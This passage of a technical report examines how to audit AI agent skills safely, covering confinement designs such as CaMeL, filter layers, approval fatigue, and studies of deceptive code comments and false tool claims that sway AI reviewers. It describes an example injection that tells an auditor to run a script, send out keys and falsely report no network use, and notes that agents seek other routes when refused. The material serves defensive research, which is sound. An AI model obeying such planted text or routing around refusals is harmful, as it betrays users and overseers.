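4. A program checks the form. It rejects any value that is not on the list and any line number that does not exist.
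5. The acting component, which may be a model or a program, sees only the checked form. It can request a vulnerability look-up or send the case to a security specialist.
6. For the specialist, a program copies the cited lines directly from the files and displays them as plain text.

Library names are an awkward case because the acting component needs a name to look up the library, and the skill's author may have invented that name. For a similar problem in coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest strict formats, such as limiting function names to 30 characters. A program could also extract the library names from the script and drop any not listed in a public package index.

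The separation makes the audit less flexible. The acting component cannot follow up an odd remark in a comment, because it never sees the comment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies a kind of task that the pattern cannot handle, in which the untrusted data specifies the next actions. An audit comes close to this when a script downloads a second script, which downloads a third. The reader can report the second script's address, but the acting component or a person has to decide whether to fetch the script, and a fresh reader has to examine it.

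Another of the six designs, map-reduce, gives each document to a separate reader so that a hostile document can't affect the results for the others. This suits a marketplace that audits thousands of skills, with one reader for each skill. It is less useful within a skill, because all the files come from the same author and the reader has to compare the instructions with the scripts.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a record of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, and an interpreter runs it and calls the tools. The interpreter stores the quarantined model's answers as variables, each labelled with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call, so it can stop a value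 altered by an injection from reaching the wrong recipient.

### Safe actions and wrong answers

These designs guarantee limits on actions. An injection that reaches the quarantined model cannot add a tool call to the plan. Likewise, in Dongol's formal model of the dual LLM pattern, an injection can only corrupt an answer.

Designs that confine the auditor do not guarantee a correct verdict. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their designs to an assistant that ranks job applicants, and find that a CV containing a prompt injection can't take over the assistant but can still improve the applicant's ranking. An auditor has the same weakness, and it matters more because the verdict is all an auditor produces.

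A false answer from the reader matters most in a pipeline that installs whatever the auditor approves, because the plan already includes installation and the false answer is enough to trigger it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, calls this effect "branch steering" and acknowledges that its design permits it. It also discusses a criticism of CaMeL's interpreter, which can still label a value as trusted when the value depends on an untrusted condition. A policy that checks only the labels might allow the installation, because the skill's name came from the user and only the decision came from the reader.

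CaMeLoT, software by Nikolaou and colleagues, can catch such a plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of all its possible steps and checks rules on every path. One of their example rules forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval from the incident-response team. A company could write a similar rule against installing a skill without human approval, and CaMeLoT would reject the plan before a reader opened any files.

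CaMeL also has drawbacks. Tallam and Miller report that it completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and they attribute many of the failures to policies that treat all untrusted data as equally dangerous. Using two models also takes more time and money. These drawbacks should matter less for an audit, which can follow a short, fixed plan and rarely has to finish within seconds.

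### Adding layers to an existing agent

Developers who can't rebuild an agent around two models can add filters to it. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, did this for CAI, an open-source framework for agents that search for security flaws. They tested 14 kinds of injection ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded against unprotected agents.

The defence has four layers. The agent runs in a container. A filter blocks known injection patterns in fetched web content and labels the rest as data. A second filter stops the agent from writing scripts that contain disguised commands. The fourth layer uses pattern rules and a model to check the agent's inputs, and more rules to check the commands it issues. With these protections on, none of the 140 attack attempts succeeded, and the average delay was about 12 milliseconds.

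That result applies only to those 14 attacks. Some filters look for particular phrases and encodings that the attacks used, so a different attack might pass. The researchers call the protection fragile and expect new model capabilities to open ways around it. They give one result for the whole system, so the contribution of each layer is unknown. Only the container can limit damage from an unrecognised attack, and the researchers warn that a flaw in Docker or the Linux kernel could defeat it.

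Mayoral-Vilches, whose company develops CAI, and Rynning conclude that today's AI security agents are unsafe in hostile environments without extensive defences. Anthropic warns that its security review action is not hardened against injection, and recommends a setting that keeps the action from running on an outside contribution until a maintainer has approved it. The maintainer can read a short change first, but carefully checking a large package from a stranger before the AI review would amount to a manual audit.

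### Why asking a person each time is not enough

A company could instead let the agent keep its tools and have a person approve each command, but people stop reading the requests. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of the requests. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the percentage alone doesn't prove carelessness.

An Anthropic test, described by the software vendor Hyrax, is stronger evidence. The human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Preferring the classifier to a tired person is reasonable, but it may not block 89% of commands that a hostile author has made to look routine. AI Now's attack disguised its commands this way and got past both vendors' classifiers.

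Approval requests are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without showing its effect (some cases involved both). A request to run a script is especially hard to judge, because the user sees only the script's name but approves everything inside it. To judge such a request during an audit, the user would already have to know whether the script was safe.

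In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar permission requests and skipping the review when they were short of time. According to the study, agents are designed to look for another route when a user refuses permission. Refusing may therefore only delay a hijacked agent, while withholding a tool prevents the agent from using it.

Human approval works better when people have to give it less often. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. The difference suggests that people do read the plans, though plans may also contain more to object to. For an audit, the company could ask for approval once before the auditor starts and once before anybody installs the skill.

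### AI Now's objection

AI Now doubts that confinement solves the problem. Its researchers argue that sandboxes have their own flaws, which hostile code inside can look for and use to escape, though their demonstration did not include an escape. They expect human supervisors to tire or trust the agent too readily, and they point out that developers without security training would miss the warning signs anyway. A mode that stops before every command also defeats the purpose of using an agent.

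They address their advice to organisations with safety-critical operations. Such an organisation, they say, should not let an agent read untrusted data if any of these conditions holds:

- The agent can run arbitrary code.
- The agent can reach security-critical systems, including its own host machine.
- An automated pipeline processes the agent's output without cleaning it first.
- The agent's output informs a decision critical to security or safety.

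Eljan Mahammadli, head of AI provenance at Polygraf AI, accepts that models can't reliably separate text from instructions but doesn't think this rules out using AI for defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames a common arrangement in which one process handles untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, guarded only by a classifier. He recommends separating these powers and putting stronger controls on the agent while it runs.

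Microsoft similarly recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should never have all three of these: untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. An auditor always has untrusted input, so the rule allows it one of the other two, but an auditor that only reads files usually needs neither.

AI Now is right about sandboxes, but its point applies once hostile code is already running. That is much less likely if the reader cannot execute anything. If code runs anyway, the attacker still needs a flaw in the sandbox to reach the host, which should hold nothing valuable. Together, these layers limit the damage even though none is perfect.

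A well-confined auditor also avoids the first three of AI Now's conditions, but no auditor can avoid the fourth, because its purpose is to inform a security decision. An organisation that runs a power station may have good reason to follow AI Now and keep AI out of that decision. Other organisations can use the auditor's findings as one source of evidence, as long as a clean report does not trigger the installation.

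### The PDF skill before and after confinement

Suppose a developer at the company from the audit brief opens the PDF skill's folder on a laptop, with no separate sandbox set up, and asks a coding agent in auto mode to check it. The table compares that agent's permissions with those of a confined reader.

| Permission | Agent on the developer's laptop | Confined reader |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The laptop, which stays in use after the audit | A virtual machine that the company deletes after the audit |
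| Files it can read | Any file the developer can open | The skill's two files and the audit brief |
| Files it can change | Any file the developer can change | None |
| Credentials | Any passwords and keys stored on the laptop | None; a program outside the virtual machine holds the key for the model |
| Network | Any address the laptop can reach | None; the outside program passes text to and from the model |
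| Running programs | Any command the classifier rates as safe | None |
| Instruction files in the folder | The agent may load them as configuration | The reader receives them as evidence |
| Report | Free text that a person or another agent may act on | A form with fixed values, which a program checks |

In the confined audit, a program downloads the folder, records its hash and copies it to the virtual machine. The reader then receives SKILL.md and fill_form.py with numbered lines. If the script contacts an outside server, the reader should enter "yes" under network access and cite the line that does so. The program checks that the cited line exists and looks up the script's libraries in a local vulnerability database. A member of the security team then reads the form alongside the cited lines and decides whether the finance staff may have the skill.

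Suppose the skill contains an injection telling the auditor to run the script, send out the developer's keys and report that the skill never uses the network. On the laptop, the auditor might do all three. The confined reader can't run the script or send the keys, because it has no command line, no network and no keys. But it may still enter "no" under network access, and the program will accept that because "no" is a permitted value.

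## Choosing what the auditor is shown

A confined reader may wrongly report that the PDF skill never uses the network, and the chance of this error depends partly on what the company gives it to read. The same script can get a different verdict when the text around it changes, and the skill's author writes most of that text.

The input can change the auditor's verdict in three ways. First, it can contain text addressed to the auditor that tells it what to conclude. Second, it can contain an ordinary-looking claim of safety, such as a comment that the security team has approved an upload. Such a claim doesn't mention the auditor and could just as well appear in honest code. Third, the input can be so long that the auditor misses a hostile line. In a file of several megabytes, the line may fall outside the part the model receives, or the model may overlook it among thousands of harmless lines.

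*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of ordinary context by giving eight models the same code with either reassuring or alarming text around it. Average susceptibility, the paper's measure of how far verdicts moved between the reassuring and alarming versions, was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for an earlier scan result and 18.4% for the author's reputation. In a simulated review pipeline, forged context stopped models from flagging up to 97% of the vulnerabilities they had previously detected. Telling the models to ignore such context did not prevent this.

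Alarming context made the models flag more of both the vulnerable and the harmless code, by nearly equal amounts. Models often changed their verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw. A detection rate can therefore rise just because the auditor flags more code overall, and a test that contains no harmless code cannot reveal this.

### Cloudflare's test of comments and file size

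In March 2026, Cloudflare's threat-intelligence team found scripts with comments addressed to AI reviewers, and then tested whether such comments work. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), published in April, describes a first trial on short extracts, in which false claims of safety mostly made the cheaper models more suspicious. The main experiment used complete scripts.

The team took 100 scripts that Cloudflare had confirmed as malicious or abusive. Fifty-two were for phishing, 35 for proxying or tunnelling traffic, seven for file hosting and six for streaming abuse. The team tested 23 versions of each, with up to 1,000 comments inserted at random points between statements. Each comment was a claim, in English, Estonian, Arabic, Chinese or Russian, that the code was safe. Seven models judged the scripts in 18,400 calls. Cloudflare doesn't name the models but calls three "frontier" and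 the four faster, cheaper ones "non-frontier".

The table shows the share of scripts that each model flagged.

| Model | No added comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
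| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Twenty comments badly misled one of the seven models, slightly misled another, and left the rest unchanged or more suspicious. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven flagged more scripts than they had with no comments.

The language of the comments mattered less, and its effect varied by model. With 1,000 comments, Non-frontier 3 flagged 68% of the scripts when the comments were in English and 82% when they were in Russian. Frontier 1 flagged 76% with English comments and 83% with each of the other languages. Non-frontier 2 flagged scripts most often when the comments were in English. Frontier 2's rates for Chinese and Arabic were within one percentage point of its rate for English, although Cloudflare reports that it was biased against those two languages.

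Cloudflare puts more weight on how much of the file the comments took up. The average detection rate was 67.3% with no added comments, 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, 77.0% at 1–10% and about 99% above 25%. Cloudflare concludes that a few comments can nudge a model towards a benign verdict, but a large number reveals the attack.

File size is a simpler explanation for most of that pattern. A few comments make up less than 1% of a file only when the file is large, and the models missed most of the hostile code in the largest files even without comments.

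| File size | Scripts | No added comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Weighting each row by its number of scripts gives an overall detection rate of 66.8% with no comments, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with 20, so on average the comments made almost no difference. They may have helped some of the largest scripts escape detection, since the rate for those fell by about five percentage points, but the table shows a much bigger drop between small files and large ones.

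Part of that drop occurred because no model could read a whole file of more than 3 MB. Each model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and the windows in this experiment ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB. Cloudflare shortened 47 scripts to fit, so 14 smaller ones must also have been too long for at least one model. Cloudflare argues that models also overlook hostile code that fits in the window, because harmless library code dilutes it. That is plausible, but the figures for files over 3 MB can't confirm it, because the models never saw those files whole.

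### What the missing harmless scripts would have shown

All 100 scripts were malicious or abusive, so the experiment could not measure a false alarm rate. A model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The 99% detection rate for comment-heavy files may mean that the models detected the deception, or that they flag any file full of comments. A marketplace that blocked every comment-heavy file on this evidence might reject a lot of well-documented code.

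Non-frontier 1, for example, had the smallest context window and could read no more than about an eighth of any script over 3 MB. Only 67 of the scripts were smaller than that, yet it flagged 90% of the full set before anyone added comments, so it must have flagged many files that it had mostly not read. Perhaps the part it read contained enough evidence, or perhaps it tends to flag large bundles of code whatever they contain. If the latter, some of the 23 points it lost came from lucky guesses. Running the same test on harmless scripts of similar sizes would show which explanation is right.

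### Thornton's paired test

Thornton's *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (2026) reported a more reassuring result two months earlier. Thornton wrote 100 short code samples in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known security flaw, and prepared up to eight versions of each. One version had no comments. The others had accurate, neutral, misleading or openly deceptive comments, or one of three more elaborate kinds of deception. Eight models produced 9,366 evaluations, but the three open-source ones saw only the uncommented and openly deceptive versions.

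The executable code was identical in every version, so each sample served as its own control. Thornton could count only the samples where a model lost or gained a detection between versions. If the comments have no effect, losses and gains should roughly balance. McNemar's test gives the probability that chance alone would produce an imbalance at least as large as the one observed.

| Model | Found without comments | Found with deceptive comments | Detections lost | Detections gained |
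|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The lowest of the eight p-values was 0.219, above the usual threshold of 0.05. These results are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Even if the comments had hidden five flaws in 100 and revealed none, the p-value would have been 0.063, still above the threshold.

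Pairing also exposed a misleading result. Thornton applied the three elaborate kinds of deception to only the first 30 of the 100 samples, which were easier than the rest. Without any comments, models found 98.0% of the flaws in those 30 samples, compared with 90.5% in the other 70. This difference accounts for nearly all of the apparent gain in detection of 2–11 percentage points over the average for all 100. Cloudflare's comparison by share of comments has the same weakness, because it compares different mixes of files.

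Individual failures can occur even when the average is near zero. With an ordinary prompt, the deceptive comments caused 14 new misses, and one sample fooled three models. With a prompt that told the models to treat comments as untrusted, the comments caused four new misses. Some flaws were hard to find with or without comments. Four of the five commercial models failed to notice that a login check leaked information through its running time, even in the version without comments.

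### Thornton's four defences

Thornton then tried four defences in another 4,646 evaluations, using Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek Chat and Sonar Pro. Without a defence, these models found 92.5% of the flaws behind deceptive comments.

| Defence | How it works | Detection rate | Earlier misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment removal | A program deletes all comments before the model reads the code | 93.2% | 17 of 57 |
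| Two passes | The model reads the code with and without comments, and every finding counts | 96.1% | 20 of 57 |
| Static-analysis hints | The prompt includes a rule-based scanner's findings for the model to verify | 96.9% | 27 of 57 |
| Comment warnings | A program looks for suspicious comments and warns the model | 95.1% | 0 of 57 |

The last column is the better guide. Comment warnings recovered none of the earlier misses but still scored higher than no defence, probably because Thornton tested the defences on several kinds of comment, including kinds that appeared only in the easier samples.

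A company should also not expect the 96.9% detection rate Thornton found with static-analysis hints to hold on a stranger's code. Thornton had checked beforehand that static analysis could detect every flaw in the collection, so the hints were bound to help. In real code, the scanner will miss some flaws and raise false alarms. Thornton also marked an answer correct if it contained a keyword for the flaw, so some answers may have passed by repeating a keyword from the hint. An audit of 74 answers found little such echoing, but they all came from the main experiment, which had no hints. Thornton did not measure false alarms, and Shahriar and colleagues found that an alarming earlier result increases them. The hints take little compute and are probably still useful.

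### Why the two studies disagree

| | Cloudflare | Thornton |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge whether a script is malicious or abusive | Find a known security flaw |
| Code | 100 scripts from Cloudflare's platform | 100 samples written for the test |
| Size | Up to 6.3 MB | Typically 15–60 lines |
| Models | Seven, unnamed | Eight, named |
| Comments | Fixed claims, in varying numbers and languages | Fixed wording of seven kinds |
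| Harmless code | None | None |

Thornton's and Cloudflare's headline results differ mostly because of file size. Thornton's samples are all short enough to fall in Cloudflare's smallest size group, where 20 comments slightly raised detection. In both studies, comments of this sort rarely prevented detection in code of that size.

Neither study let an attacker revise the comments after seeing a verdict, so adaptation can't explain the difference. The studies also don't show how well an auditor would withstand an attacker who adapts.

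Non-frontier 1 lost 23 percentage points on the same set of scripts, while none of Thornton's models lost more than about four, and size doesn't explain the difference. That model may be unusually easy to sway, but nobody outside Cloudflare can check without its name. The task may matter too. A reader can confirm an injection flaw from the code alone, but whether a proxy script is abusive depends on its purpose, and a comment can claim an innocent one. Thornton suggests that models are harder to mislead when the code itself contains the answer, and contrasts code review with AI-written reviews of scientific papers, which embedded instructions can easily sway. Both explanations are conjecture until someone gives the same models both tasks with the same comments.

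Auditing a skill is closer to Cloudflare's task than to Thornton's, because the auditor must judge whether the skill's actions fit its purpose. A company auditing a package from an unknown author should therefore be wary of relying on Thornton's reassuring result.

### Keep, remove or separate the comments

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads the code, but Thornton advises against it. In Thornton's test, removing comments raised detection for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 but lowered it from 93.0% to 89.0% for DeepSeek Chat and from 92.0% to 91.0% for Sonar Pro. Thornton attributes the drops to weaker models relying on comments to understand the code, but Sonar Pro was the best of the eight models on uncommented code. There is little evidence that removal either harms or helps detection. DeepSeek Chat showed the same four-point gap between commented and uncommented code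 in the main experiment, where it was not significant, and Cloudflare did not test its recommendation.

Removing comments would also destroy evidence. A comment addressed to a reviewer is evidence of intent, which the auditor of the PDF skill is briefed to look for.

Separating the comments avoids that loss. A parser for the script's language splits fill_form.py into code and comments, keeping the original line numbers. One reader receives only the code, and another receives the complete file. The company keeps every finding from either reader, as in Thornton's two passes. If a finding appears only when the comments are missing, a person should read the comments. The second reading doubles the cost, and keeping every finding also means more false alarms. The company could instead remove only the comments that nobody can verify.

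None of this works for SKILL.md, which is entirely prose. The auditor has to read all of it, because Liu and colleagues found most of the vulnerabilities in malicious skills there. Removing comments protects the auditor only when it reads the scripts.

The company writes part of the input, and should take the same care with that part. The wording of the task had the largest effect in the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, so the company should ask the same neutral questions about every skill. The first reader doesn't need to know the author's reputation or an earlier verdict, and a team that reviews proposed changes can leave out pull-request descriptions. Static-analysis hints are also earlier verdicts, so it makes sense to add them in a second reading, where the company can see how they affect the auditor's verdict.

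### Splitting large files without losing the links

Large files cause trouble well below 3 MB. In *MalTotal*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3 the code of 250 malicious projects in three forms. When they supplied complete repositories, 25.2% were too large for the model. That fell to 9.6% when they included only files that make sensitive calls, such as running a command or opening a network connection, and to zero when they supplied only the malicious passage, extracted by hand. Of the projects it could read, the model missed 4.1%, 3.4% and 0.5% respectively. The last figure shows how well the model does after someone has found the right lines, which is the hard part of an audit. The test also included no harmless projects, so it could not measure false alarms.

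Cutting code into equal blocks shortens the auditor's input, but it can separate the line that reads a password from the line that sends it. *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) compares equal blocks with slices that follow the data. To make a slice, a program traces sensitive information from where it enters the code to where it could do harm, such as a network request, and gives the model only the statements along that path. In a test on 2,537 packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, a small model caught 55.5% of the malicious packages when given equal blocks and 72.9% when given data-flow slices. The slices also produced a smaller share of false alerts.

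The 72.9% detection rate covers only the malicious packages for which the program produced a slice. It produced none for the other 44%, often because the code disguised its calls or assembled them while running. If a company treated an empty slice as clean, the detection rate would drop to about 41%.

*CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious program for preparing large JavaScript files. It decodes disguised code, separates the modules that a developer has bundled into one file, and removes statements that cannot affect a sensitive operation. It also shortens very long names and strings. If it can't tell whether a removal is safe, it keeps the original code. Some of the decoding requires running a small part of the untrusted file, so this step needs its own sandbox, away from the model that reads the result.

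The researchers tested it on 512 npm files of more than 25,000 tokens, of which 166 were malicious. Five of the six combinations of model and detector could not analyse about 30% of the original files, and the researchers counted those files as benign. The table gives the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash with a single prompt.

| Input | Files analysed | Malicious files missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
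| Original file | 69.7% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Prepared file | 78.5% | 24.1% | 0.3% |
| Prepared file, or its three most suspicious parts if still too large | 100.0% | 15.7% | 0.9% |

The 100% in the last row means the model read at least part of every file. In the largest files it read only the three top-ranked parts, and the researchers found cases where the malicious code was in a part it skipped. This is a good way to find more malware in a registry, but not a basis for declaring a file safe.

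Preparation can also make detection worse. Across the full collection of 4,884 files, most of them much smaller, one multi-stage detector missed 13.2% of malicious files with preparation and 9.5% without it. A company should therefore split only files that are too large for the model to read comfortably, and leave the rest intact.

If a file is split, the cuts should fall between functions or modules. Each piece needs a label and a list of the pieces it calls. If data passes from one piece to another, the auditor should see both together. A skill also links prose to code, so the passage in SKILL.md that tells the agent to run a script should appear with that script. An auditor that saw only the script might find an upload function without knowing that the instructions tell the agent to call it on every form.

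### Unread material cannot be cleared

An audit should not return a clean verdict if any material did not reach the auditor in full, whether because a program cut it short, could not open it or does not support its type. Existing scanners handle incomplete material inconsistently. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cisco's Skill Scanner joins a skill's files into one prompt for its model and leaves out whatever exceeds its limits. The paper also reports the opposite error, in which detectors treat an incomplete inspection as evidence of malice and flag harmless skills.

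Unread material therefore needs a status of its own. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, searched 65,175 skill listings for signs of privileged access and recorded 851 as "unknown" rather than "absent" because the main file was missing, used an invalid text encoding or had a malformed header. OPSWAT's *Skipped Files in Results* describes a stricter commercial rule, under which a device gets an "unsafe" verdict if the scanner skipped any file, even when it found no threats. The rule is right to err toward caution, but "not cleared" would be more accurate.

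A scanner needs to list which files it analysed, because a percentage alone can hide a small unread program in a large folder. Cisco's *Features* describes a score for how much of a skill the scanner could analyse, weighted by file size, with 90% or more counting as low risk. Cisco partly addresses this problem by reporting unreadable binary files separately. It also tells users that a scan without findings means only that the scanner detected no known threat patterns.

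An input should also count as unread if the auditor returns no usable answer. In Cloudflare's experiment, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer when a script contained 1,000 comments. If a pipeline blocks a script only when the model answers "malicious", a script that breaks the model's output format gets through.

The rule can leave more files uncleared than people can check by hand. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues counted unanalysed files as benign because nobody could check them all at the scale of npm. But in most settings, only about 3% of the files in their full collection went unanalysed. A marketplace can mark packages with such files "not cleared" without reviewing each one, and a company that wants a particular skill can examine a few files or choose a different skill.

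A "yes" on the reader's form can stand even if part of the package is unread, because one line that contacts a server is enough to show that the skill uses the network. The program that checks the form should change a "no" to "cannot tell" until the whole package has been read, since the unread part could contain such a line.

### An intake log for the PDF skill

Suppose the author releases a larger version of the PDF skill, with a preview window, a logo and a compiled program for repairing fonts. Before the reader starts, an ordinary program records each file's hash and prepares the input. It then keeps the following log, which the model can't edit, so an injection can't mark an unread file as read.

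| File | Size | Preparation | What the reader received | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | 6 KB | Numbered the lines | The complete file | Read |
| scripts/fill_form.py | 9 KB | Separated 14 lines of comments | The code alone in one reading, the complete file in another | Read |
| scripts/preview.js | 3,400 KB | Split into 118 modules with a list of the calls between them; shortened one 40 KB string | Every module, but only the ends of the string | Incomplete |
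| scripts/fontfix | 48 KB | None; the file is compiled and has no source code | Nothing | Unread |
| assets/logo.png | 12 KB | None; the reader accepts only text | Nothing | Unread |

The reader has received 97.1% of the package by size, but SKILL.md tells the agent to run fontfix, and nobody knows what fontfix does. Even if the reader finds no network access in the other files, the form should record "cannot tell".

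The company can also use the log to decide what to do next. It can give the full 40 KB string to a fresh reader, along with the code that uses it. It can ask the author for the source code of fontfix and compile its own copy, since the source code supplied with a compiled file may not match it. A person can open the logo, or the company can delete it if the skill works without it. Deleting or replacing a file creates a new version of the package with new hashes, so the company has to start a new log.

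## Checking the author's claims before the verdict

An auditor can notice a dangerous line in a skill and still clear the skill because the author claims in a comment that something else prevents the harm. If the comment refers to code in the same file, the auditor can look for that code. If it refers to a server setting or an earlier security review, the auditor can't verify the claim from the files and has to decide how much weight to give it.

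The company's own tools also produce such claims. A static-analysis program may report, perhaps wrongly, that a check protects a certain line of code. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) measured how models treat these reports.

### True and false notes on the same code

Liu and Gao used PrimeVul, a public collection that pairs vulnerable C and C++ functions with their developers' fixed versions. The study covers 916 pairs, eleven model configurations from four vendors, and 16,572 audits. For each function, a program wrote notes in the style of a static-analysis tool. Some were assurances that a check protects an operation, and others were alarms that a check is missing. The model read the function and the notes, reasoned step by step, and answered "vulnerable" or "safe". The six conditions differed only in the notes.

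| Condition | What the notes contained |
|---|---|
| None | No notes |
| All true | Everything the program found |
| Relevant and true | Only the operations that the developers' fix affected |
| Irrelevant and true | Only operations elsewhere in the function |
| False assurance | A claim that the missing check exists (vulnerable versions only) |
| False alarm | A claim that a check is missing when it is there (fixed versions only) |

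A careful reader could refute every false note by reading the function. According to one note, line 12 checked a value, but it only returned an error code. Liu and Gao compared false notes with true ones about the same operations, so the differences below come from the notes being false, not from the presence of notes.

| Model | Flaws found, true notes | Flaws found, false assurances | Fixed functions cleared, true notes | Fixed functions cleared, false alarms |
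|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

The drop for deepseek-v4-pro is based on only 29 functions and could be chance, but the one for deepseek-chat is significant. Liu and Gao then ran seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 19 percentage points for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. In the two configurations given all the true notes, accuracy rose by only about two points, which could also be chance.

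Accuracy understates the problem for models that call most code vulnerable. With true notes, qwen-plus flagged 77% of the functions, and false assurances seemed to have no effect on it. But on a later set of 300 pairs, false assurances cut its detection from 89% to 78%. Liu and Gao also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its claim. They fixed this hypothesis before running the seven additional models. On average, false assurances moved those models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable".

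### Why models check alarms and accept assurances

The written answers suggest an explanation. When an alarm points to something missing at a particular line, the model goes to that line and usually finds the check, but if it is assured that the work is already done, it repeats that as fact and moves on. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, although qwen-plus disputed assurances slightly more often than alarms.

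False assurances might be harder to refute than false alarms, because the model has to establish that a check is missing from the code. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to verify each claim. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually refute both kinds when told to verify them. The gap was wider for whole functions. The model refuted every false claim in 36 of 57 vulnerable functions and in 48 of their 57 fixed counterparts. Difficulty therefore explains part of the result, but failing to verify the claims seems to explain more.

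In the same test, the checker wrongly refuted only 2% of true assurances but 45% of true alarms, so a company can use it to throw out assurances but should not use it to throw out alarms.

### Checking each claim in a separate call

Liu and Gao's remedy takes the checking out of the audit:

1. One call receives the function and a numbered list of the tool's claims. For each claim, the model quotes the line that decides it and answers "confirmed", "refuted" or "unclear".
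2. A program sorts the claims. It keeps the confirmed ones, marks the unclear ones as unconfirmed, and puts the refuted ones in a separate list headed as contradicted by the code.
3. A second call receives the function and the sorted claims, and gives the verdict.

The evidence for this method is good for deepseek-chat but weak for qwen-plus. The researchers chose the method using one set of functions, fixed their hypotheses, and tested it once on 300 new pairs. Under false assurances, deepseek-chat found 66% of the flaws, up from 54%, and its results with true notes did not change. Qwen-plus found 84% under false assurances, up from 78%, and five points fewer than before with true notes, but both changes could be due to chance.

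The auditor needs to see the refuted claims. On the development set, listing them for the auditor raised detection by 13 points, while deleting them without telling it raised detection by 6. An explicit contradiction seems to make the model re-examine the operation in question.

Changing the prompt was easier but unreliable. The best wording presented each assurance as a claim to verify, and it raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On 192 new pairs, the gain shrank to 7 points (from 38% to 45%) and was no longer statistically significant. Liu and Gao had picked the best of four strategies using the same functions they used to score it, which tends to overstate the benefit. A company that tries several prompts on its own test cases can overestimate its best prompt in the same way. Printing the cited line beside each note did not help, even when the line plainly contradicted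 the note.

Separate checking doubles the number of calls, although the checker's replies are short. All of these results come from auditing short C and C++ functions one at a time, with claims that a checker could disprove from the function alone. An author who wants a skill to pass can make claims that a checker can't confirm or refute from anything in the package.

### Four defences against claims that the code cannot settle

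*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested false comments of that kind on 125 functions that each had a real flaw. An attacker who revised the comments after each verdict got four detectors to miss more than 90% of the flaws they had found in uncommented code. Comments that were never revised mostly failed, much as in Thornton's test.

The researchers then added four defences:

- **Instruction to distrust comments.** The prompt tells the detector to treat every comment as untrusted and to judge only the code.
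- **Code-first reasoning.** The prompt also asks for a verdict from the code alone, which the detector may revise only if it finds a genuine mistake in its reasoning.
- **Separate verdict.** Another call analyses the code without comments. The detector then receives that analysis along with the commented code.
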